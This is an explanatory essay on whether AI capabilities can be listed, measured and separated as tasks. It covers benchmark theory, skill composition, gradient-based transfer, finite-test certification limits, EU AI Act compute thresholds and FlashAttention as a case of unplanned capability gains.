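# Can AI capabilities be broken down into measurable tasks? The evidence on unintended capability gains

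## What it would mean to break capability into tasks

AI developers and the governments that regulate them mostly describe what an AI model can do by naming tasks and reporting its scores on them, such as the share of a set of programming problems it solves. This works well for a system with one job, such as a chess program. But large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and respond to requests in ordinary language, can do many things, including some their developers never set out to teach. Researchers disagree about whether any list of tasks can fully describe such a model, and about whether a developer can improve one ability without changing the others.

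Suppose a laboratory spends some months improving a model's programming. Its staff test the result and find that the model writes better code, as they hoped, and that it also spots security flaws in other people's software that the previous version missed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case much like this at the AI company Anthropic. A good task list would include "find security flaws in software", and the laboratory could test for it. But the list would not show which abilities change together when the training changes, so the staff could still be surprised that work on programming had improved the model's ability to find security flaws.

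### Tasks, benchmarks and capabilities

A task is a defined piece of work with a rule for scoring success. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) formally defines a task M as a set of instances μ, each specified by a list of parameters, so that μ = M(x₁, …, xₙ). If the task is to find a path through a maze, the parameters are the maze's width and height, the layout of its walls and the position of the goal. A system π gives a response R(π, μ), which is a number, or several numbers if the examiner cares about safety as well as success. Because the response can vary between attempts, Burden defines the system's performance on an instance as the expected value of the response, ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)].

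The score also depends heavily on the distribution from which the examiner draws the instances. The same mediocre maze-solver might score 95% on a test full of small mazes and 20% on one full of large mazes.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. In practice it consists of a dataset of questions and a metric, often a single number such as accuracy. A capability is what a model can do reliably across a whole family of tasks, including untested ones. Burden describes two corresponding styles of evaluation. Performance-oriented evaluation reports the score. Capability-oriented evaluation tries to infer the property of the system that produced the score, such as the largest maze it can reliably solve. That size should stay the same when the examiner changes the mix of easy and hard mazes. Capability-oriented evaluation is harder because the examiner needs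 to understand what makes an instance difficult.

### Why a score is only evidence

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin address the gap between score and capability in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They propose that a model has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The scare quotes are theirs, and they use the word in a technical sense that does not require a model to have intentions.

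Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. An examiner hands him some vases and counts his correct verdicts. Kevin could score well without having the ability if he had seen these vases before with their labels, or if he was sorting worn vases from well-kept ones and the forgeries in this collection happened to be the worn ones. He could also have the ability and score badly because the room was dark or he was distracted.

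Both errors occur in tests of language models. Harding and Sharadin point to BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its score came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance fell on examples that researchers designed to make those shortcuts fail. Similarly, GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset of causes and effects. In the other direction, adding a few worked examples to the prompt, or an instruction to reason step by step, can raise a model's score without changing the model.

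The full definition deals with both errors. It starts from a test for some ability, which supplies the questions and the standard of success. The model has the ability if there is some set of background conditions (such as the prompt's wording and the method of choosing output words) under which its output reliably succeeds across the questions whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task.

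Harding and Sharadin turn "best explanation" into a test. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when the examiner changes 23 to 24, and should stay the same when the examiner keeps the original numbers but writes "plus" for the plus sign. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question fails the first check. A model instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60 will usually fail the second. The examiner discards outputs that fail and measures the success rate on the rest, under several different sets of conditions.

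The test has weaknesses, several of which Harding and Sharadin concede. For an ability such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the second check has almost nothing to test. Behaviour alone also cannot distinguish two abilities that would produce the same outputs in every case.

For task lists, the more important consequence of the phrase "some set of background conditions" is that a capability is easier to establish than to rule out. One good prompt is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it can't would require testing every prompt and setting, which is impossible. So a high score, with the right checks, is decent evidence that a capability is present, while a low score is much weaker evidence that it is absent. This is a problem for safety testing, where people usually want to show that a capability is absent.

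### Where capabilities come from

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text or other data. The model assigns a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually came next scores higher. At this stage, developers choose the model's skills only indirectly, by choosing the data.

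Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, and it can cost much less than training a new one. The developer may give the model examples to imitate, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Fine-tuning is targeted training when the developer chooses the data or practice environments to improve one named capability.

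In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by running the model's code against a set of tests or comparing the last line of a calculation with the known result. The program usually can't check how the model reached the answer, so training strengthens whatever habits led to success. It is still unknown how many of those habits are specific to the training tasks.

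Transfer is a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another. Transfer is negative when performance gets worse. Elicitation means bringing out an ability the model already had, rather than creating a new one.

Creating an ability and eliciting one are easier to distinguish in theory than in practice. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if a very small amount of fine-tuning is enough to make a model succeed, this is indirect evidence that it already had the ability, and that the amount of computation needed could serve as a measure of how hard the ability was to elicit. They also argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common kind of fine-tuning that rewards the answers people prefer, mostly changes what a model attempts. After such training, a model produces hate speech in far fewer situations, but the right prompt or a little more fine-tuning brings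 it back. In the case of the laboratory and its programming model, the gain in security work might be transfer, or it might be an old ability that the new training made easier to elicit, and comparing scores from before and after training can't show which it is.

### Three claims that get run together

When somebody claims that AI capabilities can be broken down into tasks, the claim could be any of the following:

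- Enumerability: people can list all of a model's capabilities before they train or release it.
- Measurability: scores on a finite set of tasks are enough to infer a capability.
- Separability: a developer can raise or lower one capability while the others stay as they are.

Whether an ability can be listed before training is logically independent of whether it can be measured. For example, anybody can list "writes beautiful poetry", but no one has a scoring rule for it that all readers would accept. Harding and Sharadin call such abilities "benchmark-resistant".

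Exploiting and repairing security flaws is the opposite case. A tester can measure each skill separately by checking whether an attack succeeds and whether a repair fixes the flaw. But Carlini and colleagues report that the same improvements that made their model better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. If they are right about the cause, then ordinary training, at least, can't separate the two skills.

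A list of abilities as specific as organising one particular person's calendar would never end, since every person and every set of habits would add an entry. Yet it seems quite possible to teach a model one person's preferences about meetings without changing much else.

Evidence for one of these claims can even count against another. If a general factor, meaning a single statistical dimension, accounts for most of the differences between models' scores, then a modest number of tests could measure much of what separates the models. But a general factor would also suggest that it is hard to raise programming ability while holding hacking ability down. That evidence would not be decisive, because abilities can rise together across models even if an experimenter could separate them.

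The laboratory that improved its model's programming and also got better flaw-finding has learned something about whether those two skills can be separated under one way of training. It has no new reason to distrust its measurements, and it hasn't found an ability that was missing from everyone's list.

### Four things "unintended" can mean

People who report a surprise like this tend to call the new ability unintended. The word can mean at least four different things, and a case can fit one meaning but none of the others.

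- Not aimed at. A laboratory may know from earlier models that better programming brings better flaw-finding. It may train on code that includes thousands of security repairs and test for the skill on the first day. If all it wanted was the programming, the security skill was still not an aim.
- Not predicted. A laboratory may train a model on mathematical proofs in order to get better proofs, and get several times the improvement it planned for. An emergent ability, meaning one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones and that nobody predicted from the smaller ones, is unintended in this sense.
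- Not trained on. A developer who wants medical advice in Swahili may train on English medicine and everyday Swahili, expect the two to combine, and confirm that they do.
- Not noticed until later. A developer may aim at a skill, train on it and expect it, then test it with a clumsy prompt and record a failure. Three months after release a customer finds that the model had the skill all along.

These distinctions matter when reading real reports. Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" their model to have its security skills. Taken literally, this describes their aims, and leaves open how much security material the training data contained and whether anyone at Anthropic expected the result. The skills were not discovered late either, since the company's own staff found them in testing before announcing the model. A news account, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security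 Worries*, reports instead that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. This is a stronger claim, about what the training contained, and the original wording does not support it. Outsiders could hardly check it, because developers of commercial models mostly keep their training data private.

### Who relies on task lists

Developers' safety frameworks list a few domains in advance, typically including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and tie precautions to what a model can do in each. For instance, Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview includes tests of cybersecurity skill and tests related to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for severe risks.

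A framework needs a complete list of dangerous capabilities, which is shorter than a list of everything a model can do. It also needs tests on which a low score is evidence that the model lacks the capability. Even within an agreed domain, the tasks go out of date. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, has tracked their cyber skill since 2023. It began with questions in a chat window. As the models improved, it built capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately weak systems, and then simulated attacks with many steps.

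The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider has specified. That works for a system with a specified use. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". It does not list these tasks or set a minimum number.

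Heavier duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which the same article defines as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. On a plain reading, an ability that nobody has tested for isn't recorded, so it can't help set that standard. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators are to evaluate these capabilities with technical tools that include benchmarks, and to presume them in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). An annex adds other criteria, including the number of tasks a model can do without additional training and how readily it learns new ones. According to Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality", of capabilities and of risk. The Act therefore relies quite heavily on capabilities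 being measurable, though it doesn't require a complete list of them.

The Commission also uses computation to decide which models count as general-purpose. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines, a model counts if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission can make exceptions on either side of that threshold, depending on how general the model is. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission preferred this test to a list of specific tasks or capabilities. It still described training compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

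A count of training operations doesn't account for more efficient methods, so a developer who finds one can build a more capable model and stay under the same threshold. Researchers correct for this with effective compute, the training computation that an older method would have needed to reach the same result. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds for algorithmic improvements when necessary.

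Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model, for example by fine-tuning it, takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. This is reasonable if small amounts of further training make small or narrow differences. But if a short stage of training that uses little computation can raise abilities in domains that nobody was working on, the rule will not cover those changes.

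## Theoretical arguments for and against a complete task list

### Counting combinations

The simplest argument against a complete list is that skills combine. A list of 1,000 basic skills, such as using a metaphor or spotting a false premise, contains 1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 ÷ 24, or about 41 billion, sets of four, and about 8 trillion sets of five. Testing a model on every set of four would take roughly 1,300 years at one test per second.

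Burden makes a similar argument about the parameters of a task. People can combine tasks however they like (his example is solving an equation through a poem in Latin). The number of samples needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten values per parameter, testing every combination takes 1,000 tests for three parameters and 10 billion for ten.

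I̶t is easy to read too much into these numbers.

The counting argument rules out testing every combination, but not measuring the ability to combine. A calculator's ability to add is testable even though there are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, because people can check some sums and infer the rest from what they know about how calculators work. The argument also leaves open whether language models can handle combinations that weren't in their training data. If they can't, the list of what they can do is long but fixed by that data.

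### A theory of how skills combine

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect that models can handle new combinations of skills. The argument starts from a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because people could continue most sentences in several ways. The rest, called the excess loss, reflects failures of understanding. The paper's example is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." People understand that "they" means the councilmen. A model that assigns equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has an excess loss of log 2 on that question.

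Researchers have found that loss falls predictably as models grow. For one family of models, Chinchilla, the fitted law is

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is the unavoidable part. Multiplying both N and D by ten roughly halves the rest.

Arora and Goyal make two main assumptions. The first is that understanding any piece of text takes k skills, which they treat as random draws from a very large set. The second is that multiple-choice questions about the text would catch the model's misunderstandings, so that its errors on them closely track its excess loss. They define competence at a skill as the model's success rate on texts that need that skill. They don't need to specify the skills, and they think models have probably found many that nobody has named.

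The difficulty is that a model's errors might cluster on particular skills. A low overall error rate would then hide complete failure at some of them. But if texts draw their skills at random, there is a limit to how much the errors can cluster. Let θ be the share of texts on which the model makes a mistake. Arora and Goyal prove that at least a share 1 − α of skills have an error rate of at most βθ, whenever

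H(θ) + kθ [H(βα) − βα log(1/α) − (1 − βα) log(1/(1 − α))] < 0,

where H is the binary entropy function, H(t) = −t log t − (1 − t) log(1 − t). For example, if the model errs on 10% of texts and each text takes 16 skills, the condition holds for α = 0.2 and β = 2.5. So at least 80% of the skills have an error rate of 25% or less.

The result for combinations comes from joining texts in pairs and counting a pair as wrong if the model errs on either half. The error rate at most doubles, and each joined text contains random pairs of skills, which the same theorem can treat as single skills. A model with half the excess loss therefore gets the same guarantee for pairs of skills that the original model had for single ones. A tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss, so each such increase doubles the size of the skill combinations the guarantee covers, from one skill to two, then four, then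 eight. In Arora and Goyal's illustration, there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at them individually. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would then be good at most sets of eight. They count around 10³² such sets, so the training data could have contained only a tiny fraction of them.

If this is right, the number of things a model can do grows much faster than its training data, and inspecting the data won't produce a list of them. But the theory doesn't predict which combinations of skills a model will master. It covers only text like the training text, and it allows for a model that fails at many skills altogether. The guarantee also depends heavily on the randomness assumption. If skills in real text come in clusters, for instance because legal reasoning rarely appears next to organic chemistry, the guarantee doesn't extend to combinations across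 clusters.

### Skill-Mix

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a test. Arora and Goyal are among the co-authors, so this isn't an independent check. The test draws on 101 language skills that have entries or listings on Wikipedia, and 100 fairly rare topics such as sewing and duelling. It picks k skills and a topic at random, then asks the model for a text on that topic that shows all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. Another model grades the text on each skill, and on whether it stays on topic, makes sense and keeps to the length. The test is hard for people too. The researchers tried six questions with four skills each, and took over seven minutes per question.

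Each score below is the share of 100 random combinations for which GPT-4 gave full marks to at least one of a model's three attempts. Yu and colleagues stopped testing a model once its score collapsed.

| Model (2023) | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

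Yu and colleagues examined whether GPT-4 was producing new combinations by estimating how many could have appeared in training text. They used a stricter version of the test, which left out common skills and gave no credit for a skill named in the answer. With five skills, they estimated that at most 7% of the possible combinations of skills and topic had ever appeared, and GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. With six skills, the figures were 0.1% and 8%.

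The six-skill result is much more convincing than the five-skill one. GPT-4's training data is secret, so the estimates rely on RedPajama, a public dataset. If the real data contained twice as much text, the five-skill bound would rise to 14% and the argument would fail, while the six-skill argument would hold even with dozens of times more data. Both estimates also assume that skills occur independently of each other, which Yu and colleagues could check only for pairs. The scores also depend on the grader. When LLaMA-2-70B-Chat graded its own answers, it gave full marks on 90% of the two-skill combinations, while GPT-4 gave it full marks on 28%.

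The ability to combine skills seems to be partly a skill of its own. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on about 14,000 texts that GPT-4 had written, each using one, two or three skills. The single-skill texts covered all 101 skills in the study, but the texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. After training, the model's success rate at combining three skills from other categories, such as logic and physical knowledge, rose from 4% to 37%. Training on the single-skill texts alone raised it only to 5%, so practice at combining must account for most of the gain. This goes beyond what Arora and Goyal's theory predicts, since the theory covers only skills that the training text already mixes.

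Skill-Mix is also a partial answer to the counting argument. Yu and colleagues measured an ability that covers billions of combinations by sampling a hundred of them. They needed only a rule for generating the tasks, not a full list of them.

### Why training on one task moves another

The way abilities combine mostly affects whether anyone can list what a model can do. Whether abilities can be separated depends on what happens during training, and a short calculation shows why separating them is hard.

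A model's parameters are a long list of numbers, θ. The gradient of the loss on a task is a list of the same length, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. To train on task A, the algorithm takes a small step against A's gradient, so that the new parameters are θ′ = θ − η g_A, where η is the step size. Task B uses the same parameters, so its loss changes as well:

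L_B(θ′) − L_B(θ) ≈ g_B · (θ′ − θ) = −η (g_A · g_B).

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives this for single training examples, and *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) points out that A and B can also be whole tasks.

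Take a model with two parameters, a step size of 0.01 and a gradient for A of (3, 1).

- If B's gradient is (1, 2), the dot product is 3 + 2 = 5, so B's loss falls by 0.05 and B improves.
- If B's gradient is (−1, 3), the dot product is −3 + 3 = 0, so B does not move.
- If B's gradient is (−1, 0), the dot product is −3, so B's loss rises by 0.03 and B gets worse.

Nobody aimed at B in any of these cases. B stays still only when its gradient is exactly at right angles to A's.

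With billions of parameters, though, two directions chosen at random are nearly at right angles, so the effect of one task on another could be too small to notice. The size of the effect depends on how much the tasks have in common. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) analyzes this in a simplified network, where training on two tasks together strengthens the structure they share and weakens what distinguishes them, so transfer can help or hurt. Developers can also try to influence the overlap. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) proposes adding a term to the training objective that encourages a network to share parameters between examples whose gradients agree and to use separate parameters for examples whose gradients conflict.

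Among other things, the approximation leaves out curvature, which is how the gradient of B's loss changes along the step. The next term is ½η² g_Aᵀ H_B g_A, where H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss. If H_B is the identity matrix, this term adds only 0.0005 to B's loss in the example above. If B's loss curves a hundred times more sharply, the term adds 0.05 and cancels the improvement in the first case. The approximation can still be very good for one step. Garima and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in loss for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978.

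Real training takes many thousands of steps, and both gradients change along the way, so a dot product computed at the start is weak evidence about the result at the end. Popular training algorithms such as Adam also rescale the gradient before each step, which changes the formula. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a developer can keep fine-tuning close to a linear approximation by penalising movement away from the pretrained parameters, but ordinary fine-tuning has no such guarantee. Finally, the formula describes changes in loss, and a small fall in loss might change many benchmark answers or none.

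Even so, the formula is useful in practice. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply it to reinforcement learning on language models and find that transfer between domains is uneven. They use gradient similarity to choose which domain to train on next, and results got sharply worse when they removed that signal.

### Three routes to an unplanned gain

An optimisation can improve an unrelated capability by freeing compute, building computation that other tasks also use, or eliciting an ability the model already had.

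Suppose engineers halve the cost of training. If their company keeps the savings, the model's abilities don't change. If it spends them on a larger run, it can afford about 1.4 times as many parameters and 1.4 times as much data, under the usual assumption that cost is proportional to the product of the two. Under the Chinchilla law above, this removes roughly 10% of the excess loss. In Arora and Goyal's theory, lower excess loss means better guarantees for skills in general, including ones that nobody at the company has thought about.

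When two tasks share computation, the dot product of their gradients stays positive over many steps, so training on one keeps improving the other. A model that learns to keep track of variables in code may use the same machinery to keep track of characters in a story. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) supports a modest version of this. The researchers withheld the training targets for one skill, then restored them at various points in training. Compared with a model starting from scratch, a model whose general loss had fallen to a certain level needed only 30% as many tokens to learn the skill in chess, 24% in web text and 38% in SMILES, a notation for molecules. The chess models were still below the target level of competence when the targets were restored, so general progress hadn't supplied the skill outright.

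Elicitation may explain some apparent transfer. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) examines cases where fine-tuning in one language seems to improve performance in another. Its experiments suggest that many of these gains may come from a better fit to the test's format rather than from new knowledge of the language.

The three explanations imply different experimental results, so experimenters can try to tell them apart. If the gain came from freed compute, a model built with the old method and more compute should show it too. If it came from elicitation, a better prompt or a little fine-tuning should bring out the same ability in the old model. If neither test reproduces the gain, shared computation becomes the more likely explanation. In a commercial model, all three could easily contribute at once.

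### Skill that data can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet objects to task lists for a different reason, arguing that a system can be skilled at any number of tasks and still have almost no ability to generalise. A developer who can supply unlimited training data, or build in unlimited prior knowledge, can make a system score highly on every listed task. The extreme case is a lookup table that stores the right answer to each question. Adding more tasks to the list doesn't help, because the developer can use the same methods on those too.

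Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. By this measure, if two systems have the same starting knowledge and the same experience, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

In 2023, Yu and colleagues reported that Qwen-14B-Chat beat LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on well-known benchmarks of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics, but did worse at combining two, three or four skills on Skill-Mix, a constrained writing test. They read this and similar reversals as evidence of "cramming for the leaderboard", or training aimed at raising benchmark scores. The evidence is suggestive, but a model could also be good at mathematics and bad at constrained writing without such training.

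Chollet's own measure requires an account of a model's prior experience, which outsiders can't get when the training data is private. It also requires tasks that the model wasn't prepared for, so he built the ARC-AGI benchmarks, a set of abstract puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a benchmark may measure aptitude at one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

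I think the distinction matters less for safety testing than for claims about generality.

 

A model that can help build a weapon is dangerous whether it learned the skill from a little data or a lot. But a list of a model's current skills omits what it could soon learn from a small amount of further training, which Chollet's measure is designed to capture.

### The case for decomposition

The best-known theory in favour of decomposition comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It supposes that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete units called quanta. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and learns the most frequently used ones first.

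This explains why loss falls smoothly even when particular abilities appear suddenly. Suppose the nth most common quantum is used in predicting the training text with a frequency proportional to n^−(1+α). After the network has learned the first n quanta, its remaining loss comes from the rarer ones, whose combined frequency is proportional to n^−α. The network learns each quantum suddenly, but there are so many that the total loss follows a smooth power law. If every quantum takes up a fixed amount of the network's capacity, loss falls with the number of parameters N as N^−α. If the network must be trained on a fixed number of examples of a quantum to learn it, loss falls with the amount of data D as D^(−α/(1+α)).

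Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. For real language models, they used gradients to group a model's predictions by the skill they seem to depend on, and tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly follow the expected power law. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses their theory to explain why a larger model helps less when fresh training text is scarce.

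If the theory is right, a complete inventory of a model's abilities exists in principle, and the order in which they arrive is predictable. But *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of parameters well and usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The paper proposes alternatives, including a "Domino" model in which skills are learned one after another, but reports that this doesn't fully describe scaling either. A power law is also weak evidence for discrete units, since Arora and Goyal start from the same scaling laws without needing to assume that such units exist.

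A bigger problem for a task list is that quanta are whatever units the network learns, and these may not match anything a person would put on a list. A task such as fixing a bug might draw on thousands of quanta, many of which also serve other tasks. So even perfectly separable quanta may combine into tasks that aren't separable.

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers could reach very high levels of capability by building many separate AI services, each of which delivers a bounded result with bounded time and resources. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services. The system could then take on almost any task, even though no single service had general abilities or long-term goals. People would have a list of what each service is for,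 and the system's generality would come from the process of adding to that list.

One objection to the proposal is that a narrow service may need broad knowledge. A good translation service has to understand whatever its documents are about, including medicine, law and jokes. Training one large model and adapting it to many uses can also be cheaper than training each service separately, and the leading developers have mostly built general models. Finally, somebody who connects a translation service, a programming service and a web browser has a system with abilities that appear in none of the three descriptions, so the counting argument applies to services too.

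Part of Drexler's proposal still holds despite these objections. A company can restrict what a general model does in a given product by limiting its tools, permissions and time. These limits bound the service, although the model's capabilities remain as broad and entangled as before.

### What finite tests can guarantee

Even if someone specifies the whole family of tasks they care about, they can run only finitely many tests. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) examines when those tests can support a claim about the entire family. It treats the model as a black box, meaning that the examiner can query the model but not inspect its internals.

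If the claim is about average performance, the answer is fairly encouraging. Say the examiner wants the model's error rate in each of m environments, such as different hospitals or different kinds of customer, to within ε. When the environments have nothing in common, the number of tests has to grow in proportion to m/ε². When they overlap, the examiner can draw test questions from one shared pool and reweight the results for each environment. The number of tests needed is then of the order of

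(1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε²,

where δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer and V, the χ²-radius, measures how badly the best single pool covers the worst-covered environment. Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 environments and an error margin of 5 percentage points take 400,000 tests if the environments are unrelated. With V = 1 and δ = 0.05, the figure is about 8,000. Wu and colleagues extend the result to infinitely many environments, provided that a finite set of environments comes close to all of them. None of this requires any assumption about how the model works.

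Claims about every case are much harder to establish. Suppose a model takes inputs of n bits and an examiner wants to count the inputs on which it fails, to within M. Wu and colleagues prove that no examiner can do this reliably for all models, even fairly simple ones, with T tests if T(2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻². The proof compares a perfect model with one that fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. The two models give identical answers unless a test lands in the block. With 40-bit inputs, an examiner could test a billion of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible inputs and still be unable to tell reliably whether the model is perfect or has a block of 201 failures.

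Those 201 failures would hardly affect the average, so both results can hold for the same model. Which result matters depends on the claim. A company needs the average if it wants to know how often its assistant gets an invoice wrong, but a regulator who wants to know that no prompt will produce instructions for a weapon needs something close to a guarantee about every case. Black-box testing can't provide that without further assumptions.

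Knowing something about the model's structure can restore the guarantee. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which indicate whether the number of 1s in a set of positions is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an examiner knows that the model computes some parity function, 20 random tests will detect a wrong one with a probability of about 999,999 in a million. Nobody knows a comparable fact about large language models. The positive results also require the examiner to know the full family of tasks before designing the tests, and Wu and colleagues leave the case of a partly specified family to future work.

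## Pretraining experiments: engineering changes with effects beyond their purpose

In theory, an engineering change can improve abilities that nobody had in mind. Pretraining experiments can measure how often this happens and how large the effects are. Researchers train two models that differ in one choice, such as the share of program code in the data, and compare them on many tests. Training is expensive, so most of these experiments use models far smaller than commercial ones.

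If the two models received different amounts of total computation, the better one may be better only because it had more training. A side effect that the researchers predicted and then confirmed is no evidence that capabilities are hard to list.

### Effective compute

Many engineering changes only reduce the computation needed for training, and effective compute measures them all on one scale. Suppose a laboratory has a budget of 10²⁴ operations and finds a change that halves the operations needed to reach any given loss. If it still uses the full budget, its new model reaches the loss that the old method would have needed 2 × 10²⁴ operations to reach, so the run has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁴. If another change halves the operations needed again and the savings multiply, effective compute rises to 4 × 10²⁴.

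Under the Chinchilla law, doubling the compute behind a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens lowers the loss by only about 0.024. But the improvement isn't tied to any subject, so every ability that improves as loss falls can get a little better.

The phrase "follows the loss" is the weak point, because effective compute compares two methods by how much compute each needs to reach the same result, and the answer can depend on which result one picks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and the research institute Epoch AI used test scores instead of loss. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models into one capability number per model, then used those numbers to estimate how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. Their estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. They acknowledge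 that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities. A change that helps reasoning but hurts factual recall has a different effective compute for each.

### Faster attention and longer inputs

Attention is the step in a language model that lets each token use information from the others. The network computes a score for every pair of tokens, turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average information across the text. An input of N tokens therefore needs about N² scores, which is roughly 1 million for 1,024 tokens and 268 million for 16,384.

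Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, argued that the main bottleneck was moving these scores to and from memory, rather than computing them. The chips they used had 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory. Each chip also had 108 processors, each with 192 kilobytes of nearby memory that was about ten times faster than main memory. Standard software wrote the whole grid of scores to main memory, read it back to compute the weights, then wrote the weights out and read them back again. FlashAttention works through the grid in blocks that fit in the fast memory, and never writes the whole grid to main memory.

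Working in blocks is difficult because each weight depends on the entire row. The weight for a score x is eˣ divided by the sum of eˣ over the row, and software first subtracts the row's largest score from every score to keep the exponentials from growing too large. FlashAttention keeps a running maximum and a running sum, and updates them as new blocks arrive. Suppose a row contains the scores 1, 3 and 5, and the first block holds the first two. The maximum so far is 3 and the sum is e⁻² + 1 ≈ 1.135. When the 5 arrives, it becomes the new maximum, so the program multiplies the old sum by e⁻² and adds 1, which gives about 1.154. Computing the whole row at once gives the same sum, e⁻⁴ + e⁻² + 1 ≈ 1.154.

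The method is therefore exact. It also recomputes scores during training rather than storing them, so it does more arithmetic than the standard software. In one test on GPT-2, an early language model, it did 75.2 billion operations instead of 66.6 billion, but it moved 4.4 gigabytes instead of 40.3 and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. Its memory use grows in proportion to N instead of N².

FlashAttention computes the same function as standard attention, so it shouldn't change what a model can do if everything else stays the same. With inputs of 1,024 tokens, GPT-2 small reached a perplexity of 18.2 with or without it. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) Training took 2.7 days with FlashAttention and 4.7 days with the faster of two existing implementations. Dao and colleagues then used some of the time saved to train on inputs four times as long. This took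 3.6 days, still less than the original 4.7, and perplexity fell to 17.5.

The more striking results came from Path-X and Path-256, which test whether a model can tell if a path connects two points in a black-and-white image. Each pixel is one token, so a 128 × 128 Path-X image is 16,384 tokens long and a Path-256 image is 65,536. Earlier Transformers, the type of network used in nearly all language models, had run out of memory or scored no better than chance. With FlashAttention, a Transformer got 61.4% on Path-X. An approximate version of FlashAttention that skips some of the blocks got 63.1% on Path-256, where the exact version still failed.

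Dao and colleagues call these "entirely new capabilities", which overstates a score of 61% on a yes-or-no question, where guessing would get about 50%. The result was also not very surprising, since they had set out to discover whether more efficient attention would help with long inputs. The gain clearly came from freed compute, rather than from shared computation or elicitation, the other two routes to an unplanned gain. Total compute was not strictly equal, because the long-input GPT-2 did more arithmetic than the baseline, though in less time. A laboratory with enough memory and time could have trained the same model with the old software.

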